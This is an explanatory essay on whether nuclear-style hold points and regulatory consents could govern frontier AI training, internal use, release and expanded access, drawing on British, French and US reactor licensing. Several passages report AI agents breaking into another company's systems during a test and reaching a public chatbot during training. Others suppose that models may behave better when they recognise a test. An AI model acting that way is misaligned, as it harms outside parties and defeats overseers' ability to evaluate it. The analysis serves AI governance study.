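# Hold points and regulatory consent in frontier AI training and deployment

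## What are a hold point and a consent, and what stages does an AI model pass through?

A hold point is a defined stage at which work must stop until a named authority, satisfied by evidence, releases it. Builders, road engineers and nuclear regulators all use hold points. In Great Britain, the nuclear regulator can require the operator of a new reactor to get its consent before moving from one stage of construction or start-up to the next. A similar rule for artificial intelligence would cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A developer would need consent before training a much more powerful model, before using it in its own work, before releasing it to outsiders and before widening their access.

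In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents (models that act through software tools with little supervision) compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a hacking test. OpenAI then stopped parts of its training (*Path to Astra*, 2026), restarted them, and stopped again in September. Each time, OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to continue. Under a system of hold points, someone outside the company would make that decision.

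### Hold points, licences, consents and directions

Building a house in Los Angeles involves hold points. The builder must tell the Los Angeles Department of Building and Safety when a piece of work is ready, and may not cover it or continue past that point until an inspector has checked and approved it. *Hold Points*, a list from the Missouri transport department, places one before each masonry concrete pour so that somebody can check the forms and reinforcing bars. After the pour, the steel is out of sight, and correcting a mistake means breaking the concrete.

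Builders also have a weaker device, the witness point. According to Hutchies' *Hold and Witness Points*, a builder's quality manual, the inspector may come and look at a witness point, but the work may proceed even if the inspector stays away. At a hold point, the work stays stopped if the inspector doesn't come.

Great Britain's nuclear safety regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), defines a hold point in its guidance for inspectors, *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), as a point in an activity or project beyond which the operator "shall not proceed until released by ONR". The phrase originated in practice, and no statute or court judgment defines it, according to the legal publisher Lexis+. A hold point's legal force comes from the operator's licence and the powers the licence gives the regulator.

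A licence is standing permission for an organisation to carry on an activity, under conditions. ONR grants a nuclear site licence to one company for one identified site, once it is satisfied that the company is capable of the work (ONR, 2024). It does not license the reactor design. A consent is the regulator's narrower written permission to start or continue a specified activity, and can later be modified or withdrawn by the regulator. The operator of Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in Somerset, already held its licence when it wanted to begin installing mechanical, electrical and ventilation equipment in bulk. It needed no new licence, Nuclear Engineering International reported, but the start of that phase was a hold point and the operator had to present evidence to ONR. Under a similar system for AI, a company would need a licence to develop frontier models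 at all and a consent to take a particular model to its next step.

A direction is an order from the regulator to do something or to stop, whereas a consent is permission that the operator requests. Under the standard conditions in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), ONR can direct an operator to shut down a plant, and the operator may then restart it only with ONR's consent. Requiring consent makes the operator show that everything is in order before it proceeds, whereas a regulator that can only give directions has to find problems itself.

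### Safety cases

In nuclear power, a consent is based on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of how the idea would apply to frontier models. It divides a safety case into four parts. The scope describes the system and the conditions of its use, the objectives define "safe enough", the arguments explain why the system meets those objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or a regulator then decides whether to go ahead.

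Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model lacks the capability to cause catastrophic harm. The evidence includes capability tests, a report from outside experts who probed the model for weaknesses, and a forecast of how far later improvements might raise its abilities. If the model improves beyond a stated margin, the safety case lapses and the developer must write another. Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sufficient. No series of tests could directly measure a probability of one in ten million, so the claim depends heavily on the reasoning from the test scores, and a reviewer has to examine that reasoning as closely as the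 scores.

An argument from inability also works only while the model lacks the ability. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's own risk scale. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Developers making a safety case for such a model have to argue that the safeguards work, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause serious harm. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues foresaw this change and conceded that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of such systems.

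An older objection, from critics in other industries, is that safety cases give false assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Two years later, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still calls the debate over safety cases for frontier AI "nascent". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. It described full safety cases as something to build towards, and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

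### Pauses, waiting periods, reporting duties and internal gates

Four other arrangements look enough like hold points to cause confusion.

A pause is a stop with no set condition for restarting. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and used the time to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, explaining in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it first wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its makers intend. But the announcement didn't specify how much evidence would be enough or who outside OpenAI would judge it, whereas a hold point sets both in advance.

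A waiting period is a delay that ends on a set date and need not depend on evidence. Missouri's list combines one with a hold point for certain culverts. The inspection may take place no sooner than 30 days after the contractor finishes the grading, and the pipe must then pass it. If a law on AI required only the 30-day wait, a developer could release its model afterward even if its tests had gone badly.

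A reporting duty requires a developer to tell the authorities or the public something, but it gives no one the power to refuse permission. British nuclear operators must report incidents on their sites in addition to observing hold points. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act works mainly through disclosure. OpenAI (2026) names it among the legal requirements behind its Frontier Governance Framework. A report can lead to a stop only if the authority that reads it has a separate power to give directions.

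A developer's own internal gate comes closest to a hold point. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. An internal advisory group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The gate has defined stages and requires evidence, but the developer itself decides when to proceed. OpenAI restarted its largest held run on 28 August 2026, once its new safety requirements were in place. After the September stop, it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, according to a Channel NewsAsia report summarised in UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. Its safeguards may well have been good enough both times, but OpenAI made that judgement while it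 was paying for the delay.

### How developers make and use a frontier model

An AI model of this kind is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection between them. In pre-training, the first stage, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and a training program adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for a particular task.

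Post-training then prepares the base model for use. In some of it, developers train the model on more examples from a chosen field. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training program rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Human raters may judge the outputs, or an automatic check may do so where an answer is clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and computer code. Developers alternate this training with tests until the model meets their specification.

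Reinforcement learning matters a good deal in deciding where to place hold points. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. A rule that covered only pre-training would miss much of that growth. The large run that OpenAI held back in August 2026 was a reinforcement learning run.

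Testing carries its own risks. The agents that compromised Hugging Face were taking part in a test. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that a model under development may not yet have completed its safety training. A model in testing may therefore behave worse than the version customers receive.

Internal use is the developer's own use of a model, including for AI research, before or without public release. Outsiders know little about it, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one case. A limited number of staff had started using a model for long-running tasks, and it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, used what it had learned to build new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access.

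Release to outsiders can also come in steps. In a limited release, the developer chooses the users or withholds some functions. OpenAI planned to make Astra widely available but reserve its advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. A programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, was to follow. In a general release, ordinary customers can use the model, usually through a website or a connection to their own software, and the weights stay on computers that the developer controls. Some developers go further and publish the weights, so anyone can download, alter and run the model.

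### What a developer can take back

A developer can interrupt a training run and resume it later, though it loses time. It can withdraw a model from its own staff, as OpenAI did. While it keeps the weights private, it can also cut off customers or add safeguards, because customers' requests pass through systems it controls. It loses this control once it publishes the weights, because it cannot recall them. Other people can then remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody is monitoring it.

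But withdrawing a model does not undo what has already happened. OpenAI could shut down the agents that compromised Hugging Face but could not reverse the break-in. Customers also keep the outputs they have collected, which can be used for distillation, where a developer trains a weaker "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" to transfer some of its capabilities. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, and it can work even when the teacher's weights are private. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of an irreversible step, but a developer may start to lose some control once it has its first outside customers.

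Four stages in this process are candidates for hold points: scale-up, internal use, external release and expanded access, in that order. Scale-up is the start of a training run, or of a further stage of one, that the developer expects to produce a markedly more capable model. It includes large reinforcement learning runs as well as pre-training. External release is when the model first becomes available to people outside the developer and its testers. Expanded access is any later step that gives a released model more users or tools, reduces its safeguards or publishes its weights. OpenAI's scheme has no separate stage for expanded access, though removing a safeguard or publishing weights could add more risk than the first release did.

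For each of the four stages, a government that wanted to require consent would have to determine what evidence would allow the stage to begin, and how long the stage would be delayed while the developer gathered that evidence and the regulator assessed it.

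## How do nuclear regulators hold and release work on a new reactor?

In May 2024 ONR granted a nuclear site licence to Sizewell C Ltd, the company building a two-reactor power station in Suffolk. The company still needed a separate permission to start pouring concrete for the structures that matter to nuclear safety. *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, 2026) notes that it was still working towards that permission a year later.

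ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to each site licence, with almost no variation between sites. Most set a goal and leave the method to the operator. They usually require the operator to "make and implement adequate arrangements", which means writing its own procedures, for example for training or maintenance, and following them. ONR inspects both the procedures and the practice. The conditions on construction and start-up follow the same pattern, but they also let ONR stop the work between stages.

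A new nuclear station needs other permissions besides a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), whose consents concern only safety. According to ONR's guide for applicants, *Licensing nuclear installations* (2021), planning authorities decide whether a station may go on a particular site, environment agencies issue their own permits, and ministers decide whether the benefits of that kind of nuclear activity outweigh the harm from radiation.

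### Licence Conditions 19 to 22

Condition 19 covers the construction or installation of any new plant that may affect safety. The operator must divide the work into stages where appropriate and document why the work is safe. A stage becomes a hold point only if ONR specifies it. The operator then "shall not commence nor thereafter proceed from one stage to the next" without consent, in the wording of the ONR handbook. At other stages, the operator proceeds under its own procedures. ONR can also direct the operator to halt construction, and the operator then needs consent to resume.

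Condition 21 applies the same formula to commissioning, which means bringing finished equipment into working order and checking that it behaves as its designers assumed. It also bars the operator from running the plant, except to commission it, until the operator has completed the appropriate stage and considered both a report of the test results and a safety case that takes account of changes made since construction began. If ONR asks for that safety case, the operator must hand it over and "shall not commence operation" without consent. ONR can also set a hold point for nuclear fuel under Condition 4, by forbidding the operator to bring nuclear material for a new installation onto the site for the first time without consent.

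Conditions 20 and 22 govern changes, so that an operator can't get consent for one design and then build another. Condition 20 covers changes to the design of a plant under construction, and Condition 22 covers modifications to existing plant and experiments on it. Under both, the operator must classify each change by its importance to safety, and ONR can require consent stage by stage. Under Condition 22, ONR can also order the operator to halt a modification or experiment.

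The builders of Hinkley Point C have been making changes of this kind. If a high-pressure pipe burst inside the reactor building, it would strip insulation from the pipework around it. Fibres from the insulation could clog the filters of the emergency cooling system or restrict the flow of water through the core. The company chose alternatives such as reflective metal insulation. Because the design was already substantially complete, its engineers also had to reconsider the loads on pipe supports, cable trays and ventilation. A regulator that had approved only the original drawings would not have known about the improvement or its side effects.

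Under Condition 1, ONR may "modify, revise or withdraw either wholly or in part" any consent, approval or direction, and it has to do so in writing. If ONR withdraws its consent for a reactor to run, the operator can shut the reactor down, but withdrawing consent for a concrete pour doesn't undo the pour once it is finished.

### Primary powers, derived powers and flexible permissioning

ONR has six "primary powers", which come directly from the licence conditions and therefore have legal force.

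| Primary power | What ONR does with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Permits an activity that the licence or ONR has reserved | Restarting a reactor after its periodic shutdown |
| Approval | Freezes a document or procedure, so that the operator cannot change it alone | The maintenance schedule |
| Direction | Orders the operator to act | Shutting down a plant |
| Agreement | Allows the operator to follow an agreed course of action | Running a reactor past the date of its periodic shutdown |
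| Notification | Requires the operator to submit information | Handing over a safety case before operation |
| Specification | Brings an optional requirement into force | Referring operating rules to the operator's safety committee |

To get a consent, the operator needs adequate procedures for managing safety as well as an adequate safety case.

Derived powers come from the operator's own procedures. For example, an operator's procedure for modifying safety equipment may sort modifications into categories and require the agreement of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) for any in the top category. ONR can then hold up such a modification by withholding its agreement, although no statute or licence condition mentions that hold point. According to *LC20* (2021), an ONR guide for inspectors, derived powers have "no formal legal basis" and are administrative arrangements between ONR and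 the operator. They can't include consents, approvals or directions, which ONR can issue only under the licence itself.

The lightest derived power is the acknowledgement. The operator sends ONR the safety documents for a modification, and ONR replies either that it will take no further action, in which case the operator can proceed, or that it intends to examine the proposal.

An operator would still be unwise to ignore a derived hold point. The licence obliges it to implement the arrangements it has made, so breaking its own rule would probably breach a licence condition. ONR could also use its primary powers to require consent formally or order a halt.

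ONR calls this way of working flexible permissioning, and it takes two forms. In the first, ONR uses derived powers to release a project from one stage to the next. In the second, used when any formal document would be out of proportion to the risk, inspectors monitor the work more closely than usual and control the agreed hold points by other means. Neither form limits ONR's use of its primary powers.

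Most permissions for construction rest on derived powers rather than formal consents, according to *LC19*, a guide for inspectors that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reissued in March 2026. This informal system probably works as well as it does because both sides know that ONR can switch to the formal one. An AI regulator with only the informal system would have nothing to fall back on when a developer disagreed with it.

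### Choosing which stages to hold

A few hold points are effectively fixed for a new power station. ONR uses Condition 19 to require the operator to get consent before starting construction that affects nuclear safety. The operator later needs consent to bring nuclear fuel onto the site, and another consent linked to first criticality, when the reactor first sustains a chain reaction. ONR may add further stages during construction and commissioning, but says in its licensing guide that it uses these powers "sparingly". It expects the operator to manage the work and to have procedures that let ONR step in where it wants to.

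At Hinkley Point C, the operator itself divided the project into stages separated by hold points. It placed them at milestones where bad design or workmanship would sharply increase the latent risk, and where mistakes in construction or commissioning could significantly affect nuclear safety. The risk is latent because a bad weld, for example, only becomes dangerous years later, when there is fuel in the core and high-pressure water in the pipes. By then the weld may be very hard to reach.

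ONR wants operators to classify design changes by hazard, meaning the worst that could happen if a change were badly designed or carried out, however unlikely that is. Operators who allow for likelihood often put a change in a lower category, and their estimate of the likelihood may be wrong. According to the inspectors' guide, it is good practice to link the categories to the radiation doses that workers or the public might receive.

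Any such scheme gives an operator a reason to keep its changes below the threshold for ONR's agreement, which it could do by splitting a major modification into a series of minor ones. Its procedures must therefore treat related changes as a single proposal, and it must also consider the cumulative effect of many separate changes. An independent person within the company has to check that changes aren't classed too low, which would let them escape the scrutiny they need, and that trivial changes aren't classed too high, which would take up the time of people who should be looking at serious ones.

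ONR can also opt in or out of individual hold points during a project. An inspector who becomes worried about a contractor can ask to decide when the next stage is released, while a satisfied inspector can leave that decision to the operator.

Between hold points, safety depends on the operator's discipline, which sometimes fails. In November 2023, the operator of Torness power station in Scotland shut down one of the station's two reactors for planned refuelling. Four of the reactor's eight gas circulators, which drive coolant gas through it, initially failed to run on their variable-speed drives. The other four kept the reactor cool. Investigators found that the operator had been slow to carry out corrective actions after a similar event earlier that year. The incident was rated Level 2 on the seven-level international scale. More hold points would not necessarily have prevented it, because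 the lapse occurred during the station's ordinary running, when ONR relies on inspection and incident reports.

### What the operator submits and how inspectors decide

A reactor's safety case expands in stages as the reactor is built and commissioned. A pre-construction safety report supports the start of nuclear construction. ONR must find the pre-commissioning safety report acceptable before commissioning with radioactive material begins. The pre-operational safety report includes the results of the commissioning tests and an account of any unexpected ones. The operator and ONR agree in advance when each report is due.

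Every operator must have a nuclear safety committee, which reads them before ONR does. The committee must have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the operator's operations, and it cannot hold a valid meeting without an independent member present. If the operator intends to reject the committee's advice, it must tell ONR and give its reasons. For changes during construction, inspectors look for procedures under which the company finishes its internal reviews before it sends anything to ONR. The company's construction schedule must also set aside separate time for ONR's assessment, so that a slow internal review does not reduce the time ONR has.

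At ONR, specialist inspectors then assess the case. They check samples rather than every calculation, test the argument against ONR's published Safety Assessment Principles and more detailed technical guides, and visit the site to see whether the operator is ready for the next stage. They examine the company as well as the plant. An operator moving between stages must consider whether it has enough trained staff, and whether those staff understand what they buy from contractors well enough to judge it.

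Inspectors judge all this against a legal duty to reduce risk to a level as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An operator usually meets the duty by following established standards and good practice. Where none exist, or where they do not quite fit, the operator must keep adding safety measures until the money, time and trouble needed for the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to the reduction in risk. A measure is therefore still required if its burden only somewhat outweighs its benefit. Frontier AI would often fall under this gross disproportion test, because developers and regulators have had little time to settle what good practice is.

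An operator does not need all its evidence at the start. When it changes a design during construction, ONR may accept an argument that is mature enough for building to continue, as long as the operator lists and tracks what it still has to prove. The operator must complete the full justification before introducing any radiological hazard. ONR considers this reasonable because no nuclear risk arises until commissioning with radioactive material begins. An AI regulator could not assume that a model is similarly harmless while its developer is still building it, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, before any release.

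Commissioning also happens in stages, so that each provides evidence for the next. According to *LC21*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors on Condition 21, operators typically begin without radioactive material, then introduce trace amounts, then move to full active commissioning. At each stage they try to show that systems function safely and that the assumptions in the safety case hold. They also identify anything they cannot demonstrate without radioactive material. Inspectors check that the right body has reviewed each stage report, and that the operator has incorporated the results into the safety case, before the next stage begins. The operator must also have emergency arrangements in place and tested before the active stage.

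### One decision: Hinkley Point B Reactor 4

Hinkley Point B is an older, gas-cooled station near Hinkley Point C in Somerset. Condition 30 requires operators to shut reactors down periodically for inspection and maintenance, and at Hinkley Point B the interval was three years. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) had last consented to the start-up of Reactor 4 on 25 May 2018, so the operator, EDF Energy Nuclear Generation, had to shut it down on 24 May 2021. The company asked to postpone the shutdown until 24 May 2022. ONR's *Extension to Hinkley Point B Reactor 4 Operating Period* (2021) gives the inspector's reasoning.

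The company claimed that the reactor's operating history was satisfactory, that the inspections at its last major shutdown in 2018 were also satisfactory, that nothing in the existing safety case prevented a delay, and that the overall risk would remain as low as reasonably practicable. It supported these claims with an area-by-area review of the plant, which covered the maintenance it would be postponing, past faults, and any reason a particular task could not wait. Its internal nuclear regulator, a unit independent of the project, had examined the proposal and supported it.

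Even with the extension, the reactor would spend at most 1,011 days at power by May 2022, compared with up to 1,095 in an ordinary three-year period. The total was lower because a separate safety case already required the company to stop the reactor about every six months and inspect its graphite core.

Four ONR specialists, in civil engineering, mechanical engineering, electrical engineering and control systems, examined samples of the evidence. Specialists in graphite and structural integrity read the proposal and concluded that they did not need to assess it fully, in the graphite specialist's case because the six-monthly core inspections would continue. A specialist in probabilistic safety reran a computer model of the reactor with four years between major shutdowns instead of three. Some components would go longer without a test, which made them slightly less reliable in the model and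 raised the modelled accident frequency by 1.5 per cent, from 7.38 to 7.49 in a million per year.

The specialists did find things to follow up. The mechanical engineer supported the extension but questioned how a company panel had reached one of its decisions about the outage, and wanted confirmation that the company would inspect the mounting bolts of the gas circulator motors if it had to open the casing. The electrical engineer asked for regular meetings about the cause of abnormal vibration in a circulator that the company had replaced. ONR assigned an action to each of these points and went ahead with the decision without requiring the company to resolve them all first.

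On the ALARP question, the inspector in charge judged that carrying out the shutdown in May 2021 would bring negligible safety benefit. Waiting would allow better planning and a wider programme of work in less time, with fewer chances for staff to pass on COVID-19. The inspector concluded that any increase in risk would be negligible and recommended that ONR issue Licence Instrument 565.

ONR used an agreement under Condition 30(2), one of the primary powers. The agreement had much the same effect as a consent, because without it the company would have had to shut the reactor down on 24 May. A senior inspector accepted the recommendation on 13 May, about four months after the date of the company's proposal, and ONR then published the report. The station stopped generating permanently in 2022.

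This was an easy case by nuclear standards. The reactor had decades of operating records and a working model of its risks, and the company was asking to continue something it already did. A developer seeking consent to train a model more capable than any before it would have no comparable records. An AI regulator could copy the form of the nuclear decision more easily than it could reach the same confidence. That form included a dated request, a few explicit claims, specialists who sampled the evidence, a list of unfinished work and a published reason.

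### Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C

Hinkley Point C has been passing through hold points for most of a decade. ONR licensed the site in November 2012. In March 2017 it gave its first consent for construction, which allowed the company to pour concrete for a network of service tunnels, the first structures on the site that mattered to nuclear safety.

Between June 2022 and May 2025, ONR released later stages of the work, including delivery of the reactor pressure vessel (the steel container that holds the core), lifting of the dome onto the first reactor building, installation of the first pressure vessel, the start of low-voltage commissioning and shipment of the first steam generator. The builders put the dome in place in December 2023 and installed the vessel in December 2024, so ONR's permission for each came earlier. Some of these permissions may have been formal consents and others agreements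 under derived powers.

Shipping a steam generator involves no nuclear activity, but it is a hold point because a fault is far easier to correct while the generator is still with its manufacturer than after a crew has installed it inside a concrete building. Several of the other hold points precede steps that would be similarly hard to undo.

Sizewell C is at a much earlier stage. It received an environmental permit for radioactive substances in March 2023, started early building works under its planning consent in January 2024 and obtained its site licence in May 2024. At the end of May 2025, the next big permission it needed was for the first pour of nuclear safety concrete. The station copies the design of Hinkley Point C, which the company expects will save money and time and improve safety. ONR's practice allows some of these savings, because inspectors may accept results from tests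 done only on the first plant of a design if the operator can justify it.

A company can also have a design examined before it has a site, through generic design assessment, a voluntary process that ONR runs with the environmental regulators. The regulators first agree the scope, then look for fundamental problems that might rule the design out, and finally assess it in detail, publishing a report after each step. Rolls-Royce SMR, which is developing a small reactor, completed the second step in July 2024 and went on to the third. Completing the process lowers the chance that a serious objection will emerge after the company has spent heavily on a site, but it does not give anyone permission to build. In 2025 the government asked an independent taskforce to consider whether the British system as a whole is too slow.

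### Flamanville 3 and Vogtle

France's newest reactor, Flamanville 3 in Normandy, belongs to the same family of designs as Hinkley Point C. The French regulator, then called the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), authorised its commissioning in May 2024, which allowed the operator, EDF, to load fuel. EDF still needed ASN's agreement before starting the first chain reaction, before raising the reactor above 25 per cent of full power, and before going above 80 per cent. ASN gave the first of these agreements at the start of September 2024, and the chain reaction began on 3 September.

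Stopping at intermediate power levels is useful because some faults appear only when pumps, turbines and control systems are working together under load, so tests on a cold reactor cannot reveal them. At 25 per cent power, engineers can find these faults while the reactor is producing much less heat than it eventually will, and the regulator can examine the evidence before the consequences of a mistake grow. These are perhaps the nuclear hold points most similar to a staged release of an AI model, in which a developer learns from a small group of users before admitting a larger one.

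The United States used a different process at Vogtle, a nuclear station in Georgia where the operator built two new reactors, Units 3 and 4. In February 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued combined licences to build and operate them. The licences listed the inspections, tests and analyses the operator had to complete, with criteria for passing each one. The operator could not load fuel until the NRC found that the operator had met all the criteria. The NRC made that finding for Unit 3 in August 2022 and for Unit 4 in July 2023. The operator then needed no further finding to start the chain reaction or raise the power, although NRC inspectors continued to monitor the work and the NRC could still have ordered a shutdown.

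The American method gives a company more certainty, because it knows from the start what it will have to prove and faces one main decision at the end. But the regulator has to know years ahead which tests will matter. The NRC could set its criteria in 2012 and apply them in 2022 because reactors of this general type had been running for half a century. Tests for frontier models go out of date much faster, and a list fixed when a developer began planning a model might omit abilities that turned out to be dangerous. British and French regulators can ask for new evidence at each stage, but this leaves the operator less sure of what they will ask for.

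## Where would hold points sit in the life of an AI model, and what would trigger them?

ONR tends to place hold points before steps that are hard to undo or that increase the hazard. On that basis, each of the four AI stages has a rough counterpart at a nuclear station.

| AI stage | Nearest nuclear hold point | What they share | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | First pour of nuclear safety concrete | A costly commitment that shapes later choices | Concrete is inert, but a model in training may already act |
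| Internal use | Fuel on site, then first criticality | The hazard appears before the public is involved | Nobody can calculate the model's behaviour in advance |
| External release | Raising the reactor above 25 per cent power | Limited running reveals faults | A single user can do great harm |
| Expanded access | Modifying an existing plant | A change can make a safe system unsafe | A developer cannot recall published weights |

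The nuclear hold point paired with scale-up is only a moderately good match. ONR can review a reactor's drawings before anyone builds it, but a regulator can't tell from the design of an untrained model what the model will be able to do. The regulator would have to judge a forecast, along with the developer's readiness for a model that turned out stronger than forecast. Stopping a concrete pour halfway weakens the concrete, but stopping a training run halfway mainly loses time, so extra hold points during a run would have fairly minor drawbacks.

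External release resembles the power steps at Flamanville. Admitting fewer users reduces some harms, such as bad medical advice, much as running a reactor at low power reduces heat. But it does little about abilities that one malicious user could use to cause serious harm. For those, withholding functions matters more than limiting the number of customers, so OpenAI's plan to reserve Astra's advanced hacking functions for a few testers is closer to a true power limit.

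Expanded access fits the nuclear model best, because a developer could classify changes by hazard, as a nuclear operator does. It could treat a new menu as minor and a tool that lets the model run programs on customers' computers as major. The nuclear rule against splitting a big change into small ones would also apply. Publishing weights is the exception, because nuclear operators do nothing equivalent to distributing copies of a model.

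### When does the hazard become real?

Fresh uranium fuel is only mildly radioactive. Once the chain reaction has started and the reactor has run at power, the core contains waste products that keep giving off heat even after shutdown. First criticality therefore has its own hold point.

A hold point at public release, where medicines regulators concentrate their power, would come too late for many of the dangers of AI. A model that can only write text depends on a person to act on what it writes. Once the developer connects the model to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and gives it a task, its outputs can alter other computers with no person in between. Developers do this in reinforcement learning and in testing, well before release. The commentator thezvi notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that by the time of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had spent months training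 models that had access to a shared message board. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, describes another case, in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

The closest equivalent to a reactor's first chain reaction is therefore probably a model's first run with tools, in training or in testing. Most of a reactor's serious hazards come from its core, so one moment matters most. An AI model has several candidates because its hazards begin at different times. A thief can steal the weights as soon as they exist, for example, and customers can misuse the model only once they have access to it. If the regulator has to choose one moment for the internal-use hold point, the case is strongest for the first run with tools, because an accident can reach outsiders from then on.

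This is circular, because the regulator wants test results before it consents, but the tests themselves now need consent. Nuclear operators handle the same problem by commissioning reactors in stages, and a developer could do the same. It could test a model first without tools, then with simulated tools on an isolated network, and finally with real tools. This would be less reliable than it is for a reactor, because a capable model, unlike reactor equipment, might recognise a simulation and behave better there than it would elsewhere.

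### Where the comparison weakens

The most careful critique of hold points for AI is Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which examines whether the methods the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to regulate medicines would suit frontier models. Carpenter and Ezell call these methods "approval regulation", meaning that a regulator requires a company to run tests and then uses the results to decide whether the company may go on. Nuclear hold points fit that definition, so most of the critique applies to them too.

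Approval is easiest when everyone can tell what the regulator has approved. A drug stays the same molecule after approval, but people can alter an AI model by fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples) or by changing its scaffolding (the surrounding software that gives it tools and instructions). At some point the altered model becomes a new product, but Carpenter and Ezell find no clear line. Alterations also make evidence harder to combine, because reports may cover hundreds of variants of a model, whereas doctors can pool the experiences of thousands of patients who took the same molecule. British nuclear law avoids some of this problem by attaching consent to an activity and controlling later changes, so ONR doesn't have to decide when a modified reactor has become a different one.

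A deeper objection is that nobody has a full list of the possible harms. Medicines regulators know to look for liver damage, can measure it, and have good estimates of how it progresses. For AI, experts may be able to name a harm but not estimate its probability, and some harms may not have occurred to anyone. Carpenter and Ezell compare expert attempts to provoke bad behaviour in a model with the stress tests that financial institutions ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Training may also teach a model to behave well when it is being tested. Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless warn that a regulator should not automatically impose the strictest possible rule because it can imagine the end of the world.

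AI models can be copied even before they reach the market. Few people would bother to steal a drug that failed its trials, but someone might well steal the weights of a model that its developer had decided not to release, or build a similar one. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should cover large training runs, some kinds of later modification, and even the operation of large data centres. This is an argument for a hold point at scale-up, though they doubt that approval can simply be carried over from drugs to AI.

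Responsibility for an AI model is also divided, whereas a nuclear site has one licensed operator that answers for its contractors. One company may train the model while another builds a product on it and chooses the safeguards. The second company's choices affect the risk, but it often lacks the developer's expertise and private information. If training costs keep rising, a few large companies will dominate, and a regulator could supervise them more easily than the many small organisations that may start training models if costs fall.

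The last weakness is that reactor engineers can calculate when the chain reaction should begin and compare the result with their instrument readings, but AI developers have no comparable way to predict which abilities will appear in a larger model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that nobody could have known in advance that particular abilities would emerge at particular levels of general skill. An AI regulator would therefore have to rely on small steps and frequent measurement, without the theory that a nuclear regulator can also use.

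Carpenter and Ezell argue that AI may come to meet the conditions necessary for approval, and that governments can get there by experimenting with policy, learning from lighter forms of AI regulation and using better tests as they appear. The FDA's standards for trials developed in a similar way, alongside advances in pharmacology and experimental method, and cancer researchers did much to shape its practice of testing drugs in phases. A government could start by requiring tests and reports, then add the power to refuse approval once it trusted the tests. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on early mistakes being survivable.

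Their evidence on medicines also shows that companies can leave promised work unfinished for years. Companies made 85 commitments to carry out further studies on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26. ONR sometimes lets construction continue while an operator completes its proof. An AI regulator that did the same would be wise to withhold the next consent until the developer had finished the work outstanding from the last one. Drug companies have a strong reason to cooperate with the FDA because their profits depend on future approvals. An AI company that releases several models a year would need its regulator's goodwill even more often, which would give the regulator leverage.

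### Computing power, capability tests and planned use

A nuclear regulator can usually tell when a hold point has arrived, because everybody can see that a builder is about to pour concrete or load fuel. For AI, the law would have to name a trigger, which is the measured fact that brings the hold point into force.

Training compute, the number of calculations in a training run, is the simplest trigger. The developer can estimate it before starting, and the companies that supply the computing power can notice a very large run even if the developer doesn't report it. The usual difficulty is choosing the threshold. *AI Regulation*, Shahar Avin's flow chart of possible rules, which appeared by 2024, cites a tentative threshold of 10^26 calculations and adds that compute is a crude measure. Ideally, the rule would depend on a model's dangerous abilities.

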